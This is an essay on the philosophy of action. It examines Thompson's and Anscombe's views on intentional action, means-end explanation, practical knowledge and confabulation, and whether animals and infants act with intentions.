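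Thompson accepts this conclusion. He suggests that it seems absurd only if we assume that people must have a description of each intentional action in mind when they do it, since nobody has time for infinitely many thoughts while breaking an egg. But a practised typist types each letter of a word intentionally without thinking about each one separately, so the assumption is doubtful even for ordinary actions.

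Avoiding an absurdity doesn't make the conjecture true. Thompson argues for it with his example of pushing a stone. Suppose I am pushing a stone along a path from alpha to omega, and beta is the halfway point. If a curtain hid the second half of the path, you might ask why I was pushing the stone to beta, and I could answer that I was pushing it to omega. So I am pushing it to beta for a reason, and the same goes for every shorter stretch. Since moving a limb also means taking it from one position to another, Thompson thinks we can divide bodily movements in the same way.

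Thompson's argument may also apply to actions that don't involve movement. Setiya says that it wouldn't apply to keeping still, but Small replies that time can be divided as well as space. If I wait for a bus from noon until 12:07, I also wait until 12:02, and by Thompson's reasoning I do so because I am waiting for the bus.

Setiya's better objection is that I may not care whether the stone passes through beta. I know it will, but that is a side effect of the route, like the wear on the boy's shoes as he walks to school. This is plausible for a point chosen at random, but less so for the whole first half of the path. Getting the stone halfway isn't an unwanted extra, since I can't get it to omega along this path without doing so.

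Hornsby objects that I may not know where beta is. If you told me to push the stone to a point you had picked at random, I would have to ask where it was, but I don't need to know this to push the stone to the front door. She also denies that every stretch of an activity is an action. If we stop a film of Jones buttering toast after one second, or two, or two and a half, we have seen a different stretch of buttering each time. But Jones, who was just buttering toast, wasn't intentionally doing a different thing for each place where we might stop the film.

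Benacerraf (1962) discusses a similar difficulty with the word "journey" in connection with an argument about completing infinitely many tasks. If we use "journey" so that it is absurd to complete infinitely many journeys, then nobody needs to complete infinitely many to complete one. Likewise, if an "action" is something a person sets out to do and finishes, pushing a stone to the door needn't involve infinitely many actions. If any stretch of pushing counts as an action, there are infinitely many, but it isn't clear that I do all of them for a reason.

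The curtain example doesn't establish that there is always something smaller that I do for a reason either. If you ask me why I am pushing the stone to beta, I might say "Because I'm pushing it to the door." But it would be at least as natural to say "I'm not, I'm pushing it to the door," and so reject the question. The example doesn't refute the conjecture, though, since I may be doing other smaller things, such as leaning on the stone.

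### Muscles and basic actions

Anscombe thinks the chain stops before it reaches the muscles. The man at the pump contracts muscles in his arm, but normally this isn't a further intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that she calls it "preintentional", and that a sign of this is that he can't say how he is doing it. He can say that he is pumping by moving his arm up and down, but not how he moves his arm.

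Thompson could agree with Anscombe about the muscles. The smaller actions in his stone example are shorter movements of the same stone, not muscle contractions that the agent is unaware of. So he could say that the man moves his arm halfway down because he is moving it all the way down, without saying that the man contracts a particular muscle for a reason. Thompson and Anscombe disagree only if she also thinks that moving his arm is the smallest thing the man does intentionally, which her remarks about muscles don't require.

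Other philosophers argue that some actions must be basic, since nobody could get started if doing anything always required doing something else. Small gives a version of this argument about knowing how to do things. You can make a cocktail called a Gibson by adding a cocktail onion to a Martini, but knowing this is useless unless you know how to mix a Martini. You may know that too by knowing how to do something else. But if all your knowledge were of this form, you could never put any of it into practice, even if you had infinitely many pieces of it. So there must be some things you know how to do directly.

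Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic. Davidson limited them to movements of the body, such as raising an arm. Others include exercises of skill, such as tying a shoelace or playing a scale on the piano. On this broader view, what is basic can vary between people and over time, because a beginner has to think about each finger while an expert simply plays. The same person can also do the same thing directly or by doing something else, as when I raise my right arm or lift it with my left.

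In *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012), Douglas Lavin suggests that the idea of basic action is more contentious than it looks, and he links it to causalism. If every movement had smaller intentional actions inside it, there would be no mere event for the mind to cause. Causalists therefore need basic actions, but Hornsby, who rejects causalism, also thinks that there must be something we can do "just like that". For example, if you have decided to walk to the park, know where it is and know how to walk, you don't need to find out anything more before you set off.

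Small accepts the argument for basic actions but worries about a common description of them, on which a pianist decides to play a scale and her fingers then move without her direction. He compares this to a man who slams his hand on a table, accidentally knocks over a domino and watches in horror as a long row of them falls. The man knocked the dominoes down, but he finds this out by looking, as any spectator would, and a pianist isn't a spectator of her own playing. Small thinks that if she directed none of the movements that make up her playing, we couldn't explain why it is her intentional action.

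He solves this by separating knowing how to do something directly from doing something that has no smaller steps. The cocktail argument shows only that our knowledge of how to do one thing by doing another must end somewhere, not that what we then do has no parts that serve the whole. A pianist can play a scale of C major without working out how, and still be playing the E because she is playing the scale. This seems to describe skilled action correctly, and it is compatible with much of Thompson's conjecture. But the pianist can explain why she is playing the E, whereas if we asked why she was pressing the key halfway down, she would probably deny that she was doing that.

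## Whether a true explanation of this kind shows an intention

When the sister says that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, her brother concludes that she intends to make one. According to the *grounding claim*, a true explanation of this form is enough to justify his conclusion. We can set out the argument in steps:

1. The sister is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette.
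2. This "because" gives her reason for breaking them.
3. Anyone who does one thing for the reason that she is doing another does the one intentionally and intends to do the other.
4. So the sister is breaking eggs intentionally, and she intends to make an omelette.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is there to keep out the tree that is leaning because it is falling down.

The claim that a true explanation of this kind shows an intention can be read in three ways, from weakest to strongest. The explanation may only be *evidence* of an intention, as a packed suitcase is evidence of a journey. Its truth may be *sufficient* for there to be an intention, as having a grandchild is sufficient for having had a child, though having a child doesn't consist in having grandchildren. Or having an intention may *consist in* the truth of such an explanation, as being a grandmother consists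 in being the mother of a parent. A causalist can accept that the explanation is sufficient, since he thinks it is true only when an intention or something like it is among the causes. He disagrees with Thompson only about what an intention consists in.

### From a conjecture to a definition

Speaks points out that Thompson accepts not only his conjecture about smaller actions but also its converse. If there is something that someone is doing because she is doing A, then she is doing A intentionally. Together these give:

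S is doing A intentionally if and only if there is some B such that S is doing B because S is doing A.

The blog post *Thompson’s “Naïve Action Theory”* quotes Thompson saying almost exactly this, with "just in case" in place of the formula's "if and only if".

To turn this formula into a definition, we have to add that an action's being intentional consists in its meeting the condition on the right-hand side. The formula alone doesn't establish that. A figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but having three sides doesn't consist in having three angles. Speaks observes that Thompson comes close to making the further claim but doesn't quite make it. Russell does make it in *Acting as a Reason*, where he says that an intentional action is one done *as* a reason, not *for* a reason. If Jane raises her arm intentionally, that is because she does something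 else, such as moving her body into a certain position, out of raising her arm.

The definition makes the sister's omelette-making intentional because she is breaking eggs for its sake. But her egg-breaking is intentional only if she is doing something smaller because she is breaking the eggs. It isn't enough that breaking them serves the omelette. So on this definition, if a pianist does nothing smaller for the sake of playing an E, she isn't playing the E intentionally, even if she is playing it because she is playing a scale. That is hard to believe. Thompson would say that there is always something smaller, but this is the doubtful part of his conjecture.

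The grounding claim doesn't depend on this, because it only requires that a true explanation of this kind shows an intention, not that every intention has such an explanation. Even if there were a smallest thing that the sister does intentionally, her brother would still be right about the omelette.

### Purposes without intentions

In *Essentially Intentional Action*, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis describe a sleepwalker, David, who gets up, goes to his sister's room and pulls on the handle of the locked door. Someone watching could truly say that he is trying to open it. But if his sister complains in the morning, David can truly say that he wasn't trying to open her door, because he was asleep. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis's explanation is that "try" has two senses. In the weaker sense, David is trying to open the door if he is doing something in order to open it, while the stronger sense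 also requires that he do this intentionally.

If they are right, a person can do one thing in order to do another without doing it intentionally. A defender of the grounding claim will answer that David had a purpose but no reason, so premise 2 is false of him. This answer is reasonable and fits Butterfill's view that people do some purposive actions without being aware of reasons for them. But then it isn't enough to know that David is pulling the handle in order to open the door. We also need to know whether his purpose is a reason, and the obvious way to find out is to ask whether he is acting intentionally.

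Cases in which people are wide awake raise a different problem. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) describes a chess game against a friend who has a 99 per cent chance of winning. She will be devastated if she loses or if she notices that you aren't trying your hardest, and she is good at noticing. You enjoy the game and don't mind who wins. The best thing you can do is try to beat her and rely on failing. So you bring out your knight in order to win, although you neither want nor intend to win. In a simpler case, someone tries to push over a brick wall for exercise, certain that it won't move.

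One might object that these people are only pretending to try. Holguín and Lederman reply with the example of a man who pushes on a wall in a demonstration for the shareholders of a company that builds walls. If he were only pretending to try, the demonstration would be a fraud, because withstanding a pretence proves nothing about the wall.

Thompson could appeal to his suggestion that "intend" has a weak sense, perhaps the one we express by "decided to". That suggestion worked quite well for the man with the stuck jar, who thought he would probably fail, but it doesn't work for the wall. Holguín and Lederman point out that if you are certain a wall won't fall, you can't properly say that you have decided to push it over, though you can say that you are trying to. So Thompson seems to be wrong that trying to do something always involves intending to do it.

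This is only a limited problem for the grounding claim. The chess player can explain his move by saying "I'm trying to win", and trying to win is something he intends to do. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying to do something is always intentional, at least in their sense of "try". So the player does have an intention, but it is to try to win, and a listener who concluded that he intended to win would be wrong.

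Suppose the wall starts to give way before the man notices. He is leaning on it in order to push it over, and he is now pushing it over. "He's leaning on it because he's pushing it over" seems to meet all the conditions for a means-end rationalization, yet he would be horrified to hear it. His wish for exercise isn't a rival reason that would make the explanation false, because he is getting his exercise by trying to push the wall over. So a true means-end rationalization doesn't seem to guarantee an intention to do the explaining action, although the man certainly intends something.

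Such cases are special because the person's reasons for trying aren't reasons for succeeding. The chess player tries to win to spare his friend's feelings, but sparing them is a reason to lose. The sister tries to make an omelette because her father needs breakfast, which is also a reason to make one. Holguín and Lederman suggest that when all of a rational person's reasons for trying to do something are also reasons for doing it, she intends to do it. If so, the brother's inference is safe in ordinary cases, and in strange ones he can check whether the reasons for trying are also reasons for succeeding. They also suspect that trying without intending takes some sophistication, so trying may be a more reliable sign of intention in many animals than in adult humans.

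Whether such an explanation shows an intention also depends on what an intention is. Michael Bratman's influential theory treats intentions as plan-like states that we settle on in advance, resist reconsidering and fit our other plans around. Levy, in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, objects that people also do things intentionally on the spur of the moment, such as catching a ball that suddenly flies past. "I was reaching out because I was catching the ball" is a good explanation, but the catcher had no time to plan. Bratman suggests that the catcher may have no intention to catch this particular ball, only a standing policy of protecting himself from flying objects. Levy answers that the catcher might never have caught a flying object before.

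The man catching the ball has an intention if an intention can be just what someone is aiming at in acting, but if intentions have to be like plans, he is a counterexample to the grounding claim. So from a true means-end rationalization we can infer an aim, but not all the habits of a planner. In particular, we can't infer that the person would look for another way of reaching the aim if the first one failed, and Levy thinks the catcher typically wouldn't.

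### The charge of circularity

Suppose the brother finds his sister in the kitchen at three in the morning and wonders whether she is sleepwalking. He can't settle this by arguing that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, that this is her reason, and that she is therefore acting intentionally. He can't know that the "because" gives her reason unless he already knows that she is acting intentionally.

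Anscombe's contrast between intentions and predictions is circular in the same way. Speaks notes that a student's wish to annoy her parents could be evidence that she will fail her exam, but only for someone who supposes that she intends to fail. Anscombe also says explicitly that an answer to "Why?" may cite no evidence and still not give a reason for acting, as when the man says he knocked over the cup because a face startled him.

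The best reply is that some concepts can be understood only together. For example, nobody could understand what a parent is without understanding what a child is. We teach children both words together by showing them families, rather than teaching one word and then using it to define the other. "Acting for a reason" and "acting intentionally" may be related in the same way. If so, an account of one is not flawed just because it mentions the other.

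Levy's approach suggests that we can still learn something from concepts we can't break down. He and some other philosophers take intentional action as basic, just as some theorists of knowledge take knowledge as basic. He then uses intentional action to explain intending. On his view, someone who acts with the intention of making a sandwich is either making one intentionally or performing a failed case of doing so. The man with jelly and the man without it needn't share any state of mind called an intention. One can doubt this account, but it is informative even though it doesn't define intentional action.

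This reply answers the charge that the grounding claim is nonsense, but it doesn't support the version on which having an intention consists in the truth of a means-end rationalization. If we can understand each only through the other, neither is more basic. Levy also starts from intentional action rather than from explanations that connect one action with another.

Anyone defending the strongest version must therefore say more about the "because". Russell tries to, but like Fritts he appeals to the agent's practical reasoning, and he has the same trouble she had with her shopper's eggs. Someone baking both bread and cupcakes could reason from either to pouring flour, and Russell needs to explain what makes baking the bread the explanation without just saying that the flour was for the bread. Without an analysis of the "because", we have no good argument that having an intention consists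 in the truth of such an explanation.

The circle is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know what his sister is up to. A DNA test can show both that one person is another's parent and that the other is her child, without our having to establish either fact first. Likewise, if the brother sees his sister throw out a bad egg and take another, this supports both the explanation and the claim that she has the intention. In ordinary life he also already knows that she acts for reasons, so he learns from her answer which intention she has. But someone who doubted that she had any intentions would also doubt that her "because" gave a reason, and her answer alone couldn't remove that doubt.

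So the explanation is good evidence of an intention. If it is true and its "because" gives a reason, the agent has some intention, and normally the intention to do the larger action. But the explanation doesn't independently prove that the agent is the kind of thing that can have intentions.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thinks that acting intentionally also requires *practical knowledge*, which is knowing what you are doing without having to observe yourself. If that is right, the sister can't be making an omelette intentionally unless she knows she is making one, and her brother should consider whether she knows this before he credits her with the intention.

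Anscombe's best-known illustration of practical knowledge is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the list doesn't match because the man picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list in that it guides the action. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas and calls such knowledge "the cause of what it understands".

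In Russell's example, you sit on your phone and it dials a friend's number. When you hear it ringing, you know that you are calling someone, but that doesn't make the call intentional. Even if you had decided to ring her at that moment and were reaching for the phone, the call already under way would be an accident, because your knowledge had nothing to do with it.

Davidson gives the most famous objection. He imagines a man trying to make ten legible copies at once by pressing hard as he writes on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, and he isn't confident that it is. But if he is making ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing so intentionally. "I'm pressing hard because I'm making ten copies" would then be true and would give the man's reason, though he doesn't know that he is making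 ten copies.

*Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) describes two replies by Thompson. The first is that practical knowledge is knowledge of what is under way, not of what will get done. An ordinary clerk would check the copies and start again if the bottom ones were too faint, and he would know throughout that he was making ten copies. The second is that Davidson's man, who apparently has only one chance, is like someone buying a lottery ticket. Thompson allows us to say that he made the copies intentionally if we like, but holds that this isn't the sort of action Anscombe was writing about. Small similarly compares him to an untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile and could succeed only by luck.

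Quillien's research on people's ordinary judgments gives some support to the point about luck. When people deny that someone brought about a lucky outcome intentionally, they also deny that it happened because of that person's desire for it. Quillien takes this as support for a causal theory, in which people look for a strong causal link between desire and outcome. We would also expect this result if "intentionally" and this sort of "because" apply together.

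But luck doesn't explain all the counterexamples. Shepherd and Carter discuss the baseball player Albert Pujols, who in 2003 got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, when the average player managed about 26 per cent. He got more hits than other players because he was better at controlling the bat, so it would be odd to call his hits lottery wins, and he surely got many of them intentionally. Yet someone who fails nearly two times in three generally can't know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter conclude that an action can be intentional even if the agent could easily have failed, whereas a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false.

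John Schwenkler, a sympathetic reader of Anscombe, accepts that there are exceptions but calls them "decidedly unusual". Shepherd and Carter think they are very common. They give the example of a woman who cracks eggs and intends not to let any egg run down the outside of the bowl. She often fails. When she succeeds, she does so intentionally, but she could hardly have known beforehand that she would succeed that time.

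A defender might still say that all these people know what they are *in the middle of* doing. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes this as a recent line of defence and argues that it fails. A case from Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis seems to show why. A man whose house has run out of water goes out on a pitch-black night to work the pump. His landlord has told him that the pump works, and it does, but the landlord often lies. The man is intentionally replenishing the water supply, but he doesn't know that he is, because he doesn't know that the pump works, and if it didn't, he wouldn't even have started to replenish the supply. So it doesn't help to limit the claim to what he is in the middle of doing.

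Juan Piñeros Glasscock argues against the thesis with an example that involves neither bad luck nor a difficult task. Sisyphus is mopping a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At the start he knows that he is cleaning the floor intentionally, but by the end he is only pushing dirty water about. Suppose that whenever he is cleaning intentionally he knows it, and that he can know it at one moment only if it is still true a moment later. Then if he is cleaning intentionally now, he will still be doing so a moment from now, and so on until the end, when he plainly isn't. So there must be a time at which he is cleaning the floor intentionally without knowing it. Some philosophers deny that knowledge needs such a margin for error, which makes this argument easier to resist than the case of the man at the pump in the dark.

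Russell keeps the thesis by changing what the agent has to know. She has to know that kneading dough is a way of baking bread, and to use this knowledge in deciding what to do, but she needn't know that she is baking bread. This fits the idea that practical knowledge guides action, and it doesn't require her to know that she will succeed. But Russell also says that if she is right only by luck about how to do something, she doesn't do it intentionally. He would apparently have to deny that the man with the lying landlord is replenishing the water intentionally, although the man does exactly what he set out to do, in the way he meant to.

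It seems, then, that a person can intend to do something, and be doing it for the sake of something else, without knowing that she is doing it. The requirement that she have some idea of what she is doing is harder to give up. The man in the dark knows that he is working the handle and what he is working it for, while David the sleepwalker knows neither. This weaker requirement is enough to distinguish them, and a person who meets it can usually answer the question "Why?".

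### When people are wrong about their own reasons

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a paper called *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

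People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who said later that something had been wrong raised the figure to no more than about 26 per cent. The others explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of them mentioned details that only the substituted face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the original face. Their answers sounded much like the ones people gave about faces they really had chosen. Psychologists call this kind of sincere invention *confabulation*.

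The experiment doesn't refute Anscombe, because her thesis is about what people know while they are acting. These people were explaining a choice they had already made, after the experimenter had misled them about what it was. They were wrong about what had made them prefer the face, but if one of them had said "I'm pointing at this one because I'm choosing the face I prefer", that would have been true, and the results don't cast doubt on it.

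A confabulated answer isn't a counterexample to the grounding claim either, because the claim applies only to true explanations. But it is hard to know which explanations are true. People can produce a reason without any sense that they are guessing, so a ready, sincere answer to "Why?" doesn't settle what someone's reason was. The sister's answer about the omelette is much safer than an answer about earrings, because she is still making the omelette and her brother can check. If he sees her heat the butter and pour in the eggs, he has grounds for believing her that don't depend on her word.

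## Plants, animals and infants

The brother can work out what his sister is doing from the butter and the eggs, without asking her, and we also explain what things are doing when they couldn't answer. The right ventricle is contracting because it is pumping blood to the lungs. A seedling on a windowsill is bending because it is growing towards the light. In each example, one thing is carrying out both a smaller and a larger process, the larger process is under way, and the smaller one serves it. Yet nobody thinks that a ventricle or a seedling intends anything.

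Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, points out that the ventricle is supposed to pump blood to the lungs, so one that doesn't has failed. Castañón Schroder (2025), in *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life*, a master's thesis from Barcelona, notes that we can describe a volcano's heating up as part of a longer process that ends in an eruption. But a volcano that cools down again hasn't failed at anything.

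Ruth Millikan explains this kind of purpose by history. Roughly, contracting has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood by contracting, which helps explain why hearts exist now. So "The ventricle is contracting because it is pumping blood" can be true and tell us what the contraction is for, even though the ventricle doesn't want or represent anything. We therefore can't infer an intention just from knowing what a step is for. The sister differs from the ventricle in at least three ways that might matter: she can choose other means, she can make mistakes, and she is aware of a reason for what she does.

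### Choosing, erring and knowing why

If the sister can't find her whisk, she uses a fork. In *Making Sense of Animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley (not the Hurley who reviewed Thompson's book) thinks this kind of flexibility is typical of intentional agents, who can try, fail and try again by other means. Butterfill describes a similar standard test, under which behaviour is purposive if the goal could have led to any of several actions and normally leads to the most suitable one.

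A seedling has a little of this flexibility. If you turn the pot, it bends the other way, and in the dark it grows tall and thin, which also tends to bring it into the light. These are fixed responses to light and darkness, and a plant could have many more of them without choosing anything. A better sign of choice is behaviour that depends on what a creature has learned about getting some outcome and on whether it still wants that outcome.

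Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine devised a test of this in rats. In Butterfill's simplified description, a rat learns that pressing a lever delivers sugar solution. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and withhold the solution until the rat recovers. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes the solution. Once some solution arrives, the rat avoids it and stops pressing. Butterfill argues that if the rat were only responding to an association between the lever and the solution, its aversion should have reduced the pressing from the start. He thinks the rat pressed in order to get the solution, and had not yet found out that it no longer liked it.

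This version of the experiment isn't decisive, because a rat that pressed out of habit would also press vigorously at first, and the solution might then deter it as an electric shock would. The evidence would be stronger if the rat encountered the solution elsewhere and then pressed less on its return, even though pressing now produced nothing. Butterfill says that the real experiments had controls he leaves out, and he allows that someone might still explain the results by association. But he is right that we can find out whether an animal is acting for the sake of an outcome by changing how much it likes that outcome, without asking it anything.

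Mistakes are another possible sign of intention. Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed, unaware that someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, reports Anscombe's view that the bird landed on the twig intentionally but landed in the lime unintentionally, though there was only one landing. Hearts go wrong too, but a ventricle that flutters uselessly is malfunctioning. Nothing is wrong with the bird, because landing on the twig would have got it the seed if the twig had been clean.

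A seedling that bends towards a lamp too weak to keep it alive is also not defective. We might call its bending a mistake, but the bird's mistake involves more. The bird saw the twig and the seed and was wrong about what it would be landing on. If it gets away, it may avoid such twigs in future, whereas the seedling will keep bending towards the lamp. So the possibility of mistakes distinguishes the bird from the seedling only if a mistake requires perception, and perhaps the ability to learn.

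Requiring awareness of a reason clearly rules out the ventricle and the seedling. If such awareness means recognizing that some fact counts in favour of what one is doing, the requirement probably rules out the bird and the rat too. We then have to decide whether these animals lack intentions or the requirement is too strict.

### Anscombe's cat

Anscombe defines intentional action by a question that only language users can answer, yet she thinks animals have intentions. In section 47 of *Intention*, she says we attribute intentions to them because "we describe what further they are doing in doing something". For example, we say that a cat is stalking a bird in crouching and slinking along. We even ask why the cat is slinking like that, and answer for it: "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it."

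We can apply the grounding claim to a creature that can't speak, such as a cat. We explain the cat's crouching by the larger action it serves and conclude that the cat intends to catch a bird. The cat doesn't have to tell us anything, and it can't invent a reason the way people did in the experiment with the switched photographs.

Anscombe knows that a description in terms of a larger process isn't enough to show intention, since we can give one for a volcano. In the passage Marcus quotes, she adds the cat's perception of the bird and what the cat does if it catches the bird. This excludes the ventricle, which doesn't perceive the lungs. The cat can slink towards a particular tree because it knows there is a bird in it.

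Richter observes, however, that if we say the cat is stalking the bird, we have already said that it is trying to catch it. So we can't first establish that the cat is stalking and then discover that it has an aim. The brother faced the same problem when he wondered whether his sister was sleepwalking. But we can describe the cat's movements in more neutral terms and see what explains them best. If the cat freezes when the bird looks up, stays behind the hedge and pounces once it is close, "stalking" is the best description.

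Philosophers who follow Anscombe disagree about what makes such a description correct. Richard Moran and Martin Stone stress that when a person states her intention, she gives us a standard for judging whether what she does next is a mistake, which they think natural behaviour can't provide. Martin Gustafsson objects that animal intentions would then be a fiction, because nothing about a dog could make one account of its aim right and another wrong. On his reading of Anscombe, we rely on what is good for animals of that kind, so we describe a small bird as aiming to peck at seed rather than to get stuck in lime.

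Richter replies that we can often just see what an animal is trying to do. It may be obvious that a bird is pecking at seed even if we don't know its species, or that a dog is trying to eat chocolate even though chocolate can poison dogs. These examples show that what is good for a species doesn't determine what one of its members is trying to do. But looking can also mislead us. In a speeded-up film, a climbing bean seems to grope for its pole. We could learn more about the dog by moving the chocolate or hiding it under a bowl and watching what happens than by looking once.

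### Forms of life

Castañón Schroder uses the animal's kind differently, to explain what unites its movements. He thinks a person's movements make up a single action because she is aware of her own means and ends. An animal lacks this self-consciousness, so its movements are united by its form of life, the kind of living thing it is. He takes this idea from Thompson's work on statements like "The cat has four legs", which describe a kind and remain true even when one cat has lost a leg. "Because he's a dog" makes some sense as an answer to why a dog runs in circles after eating, but "Because he's human" would be a strange explanation of anything a person did for a reason.

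The view is right that we often need to know what kind of creature we are watching. Chameleons change colour for camouflage or signalling, for example, while some amphibians do it mainly to control their temperature. But this is also true of plants, which have forms of life too. If we know that seedlings grow towards light, we can identify the larger process that a seedling's bending belongs to, but we can't conclude that the seedling intends anything.

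The view also doesn't easily explain behavior that individual animals learn. Rats don't generally press levers, and saying that rats typically find new ways to get food doesn't tell us what a particular rat is pressing a particular lever for.

### Does intending require reasoning about reasons?

Other philosophers deny that animals act intentionally at all. Davidson's argument for this, as Castañón Schroder sets it out, goes roughly as follows:

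1. Acting intentionally requires having beliefs.
2. Having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief, which is the concept of something that can be true or false.
3. Having that concept requires grasping the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be.
4. Only creatures that communicate in language can grasp that difference, because they come across other people's interpretations of a shared world.
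5. So only creatures with language act intentionally.

Davidson accepted that we can explain what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, but he thought they don't really have those beliefs.

The second premise is the doubtful one. John Searle describes a cat that chases a bird until the bird hides in a tree. The cat can no longer see or smell the bird, but stays ready to attack in case it comes out. This is hard to understand unless the cat believes the bird is still up there. To have that belief, the cat seems to need some way of keeping track of the bird, but not the concept of a belief.

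The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such demanding requirements would exclude much of what people do, since we don't deliberate about our habits. And if infants aren't already agents of a simpler kind, it would be hard to explain how they grow into agents who reason. The encyclopedia calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". But someone could accept that a cat acts and still deny that it acts *intentionally*. Marcus quotes Matthew Boyle saying that only rational creatures act intentionally, because only they can determine which ends are worth pursuing.

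Marcus agrees that only rational creatures have this power, but thinks that animals have intentions without it. He even thinks that a cat stalking a bird has practical knowledge. He argues that the cat keeps out of the bird's sight because it is stalking the bird, so it must know that it is stalking. But while the cat has to keep track of the bird and whether the bird can see it, it isn't clear that it also needs to know what it is doing.

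Marcus's account of how animal and human intentions differ is more convincing. A person can decide to catch a mouse and do nothing about it until next week. A cat's intention exists only in what the cat is doing, even if it is just waiting, or struggling to get out of someone's arms. People can also act against aims they still have. Marcus imagines a graduate student who has been offered a wonderful job that he can take only if he submits the final version of his dissertation in the morning. The night before, in despair, he pours coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. Marcus thinks the student still intends to get the job. But if a cat gives up something it takes to be necessary for catching a bird, it no longer intends to catch the bird.

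If this is right, the grounding claim is in one respect easier to defend for cats than for people, because a cat has no intentions apart from the ones in its behaviour. Some other animals may be more like us. The encyclopedia mentions Kaufmann's argument that chimpanzees make fairly sophisticated plans, and Marcus says he is describing two forms of agency without deciding which species have which.

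### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks the dispute arises partly because philosophers assume that all purposive actions need the same kind of explanation. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Ashwin's reason may be that she likes lilies, or that she likes getting flowers of any sort. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists say that which of these is his reason depends on his state of mind, for instance on which belief he acts on. Teleologists say that it depends on the function of his action. For them, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if his action normally achieves its purpose only when the recipient likes lilies.

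Butterfill argues that each group is right about some actions. The rat presses the lever for a purpose but probably can't think about reasons, so the Mentalists' explanation doesn't apply to it. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. Butterfill says Teleologists can't explain this, because they identify the reasons for an action with the conditions under which it normally works, and those conditions always favour the action.

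Tom's case is less persuasive than the rat's, because what explains an action may differ from what makes it irrational. A Teleologist could say that Tom overtakes because showing off often impresses people, and that he is irrational because he knows it won't work this time.

Even so, the distinction is useful, and it applies within a single person's life. Someone who runs for a bus may be trying to reach it before it leaves, or hoping that the driver will see her and wait, and she may not have thought about which. She is still running in order to catch the bus, just as the rat presses the lever in order to get the sugar. We can credit both with an aim, but not with a view about why their action is a good way to achieve it. Butterfill accepts that the rat intends to get the sugar solution. Anyone who thinks that intending requires awareness of one's reasons will disagree, though they may agree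 about everything the rat does and why.

### What infants expect

Psychologists have studied how early in life people start to explain actions by goals. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The small circle then either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so the researchers concluded that the infants had expected the circle to take the direct route to its goal. Another group, which had first watched the circle jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, looked about equally long at both movements.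 In a 1999 study, nine-month-olds responded as the one-year-olds had, but six-month-olds did not.

Gergely and Csibra later called this way of understanding actions the *teleological stance*. They think infants connect a movement with a goal and with any obstacles, without attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action* (Peters 2019) explains that Gergely and Csibra understand goals as engineers do when building a system that reaches the same state from different starting points. Other psychologists have suggested that infants do attribute mental states, or that they have merely learned how things usually move. The second group of infants counts against the idea that a pointless jump is simply more interesting to watch. But it is hard to tell from looking times whether an infant thinks the circle wants something or only expects it to move efficiently.

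On any of these readings, the experiments are about how observers explain actions, not about what the observed agent intends. The circle on the screen didn't intend anything, so if the infants took it to be jumping in order to reach the larger circle, their means-end explanation was false. Adults do the same when they watch cartoons. So the fact that such an explanation comes naturally to us is no evidence that it is true, and the grounding claim is only about true explanations.

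Some researchers think older children and adults also explain actions without mentioning mental states. In a well-known task, children watch someone put an object in one box and leave the room. While she is away, another person moves it to a second box. Three-year-olds say she will look in the second box, where the object is. From about four, children say she will look where she left it. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler suggest three-year-olds predict what she has good reason to do, given the facts. Perner and his colleagues claim that adults usually think this way too. One example is that Bernhard the baker gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven, an explanation that doesn't mention anything in his mind.

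Peters replies that adults who explain actions this way are using shorthand. If someone asks why a woman is phoning her boss, "To give notice" is a good answer, but it becomes very odd if the speaker adds "but she doesn't intend to give notice." He infers that people who accept the short answer have already attributed an intention to her. He also cites social psychology research to argue that adults explain actions mainly by attributing mental states.

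The oddness shows that accepting the short answer commits us to her having the intention, but not that the answer is shorthand for a report of that intention. "This tile is square, but it doesn't have four corners" is just as odd, yet "square" isn't shorthand for a remark about corners. Thompson would also expect the longer answer to sound odd, since he thinks anyone who is doing something intentionally intends to do it.

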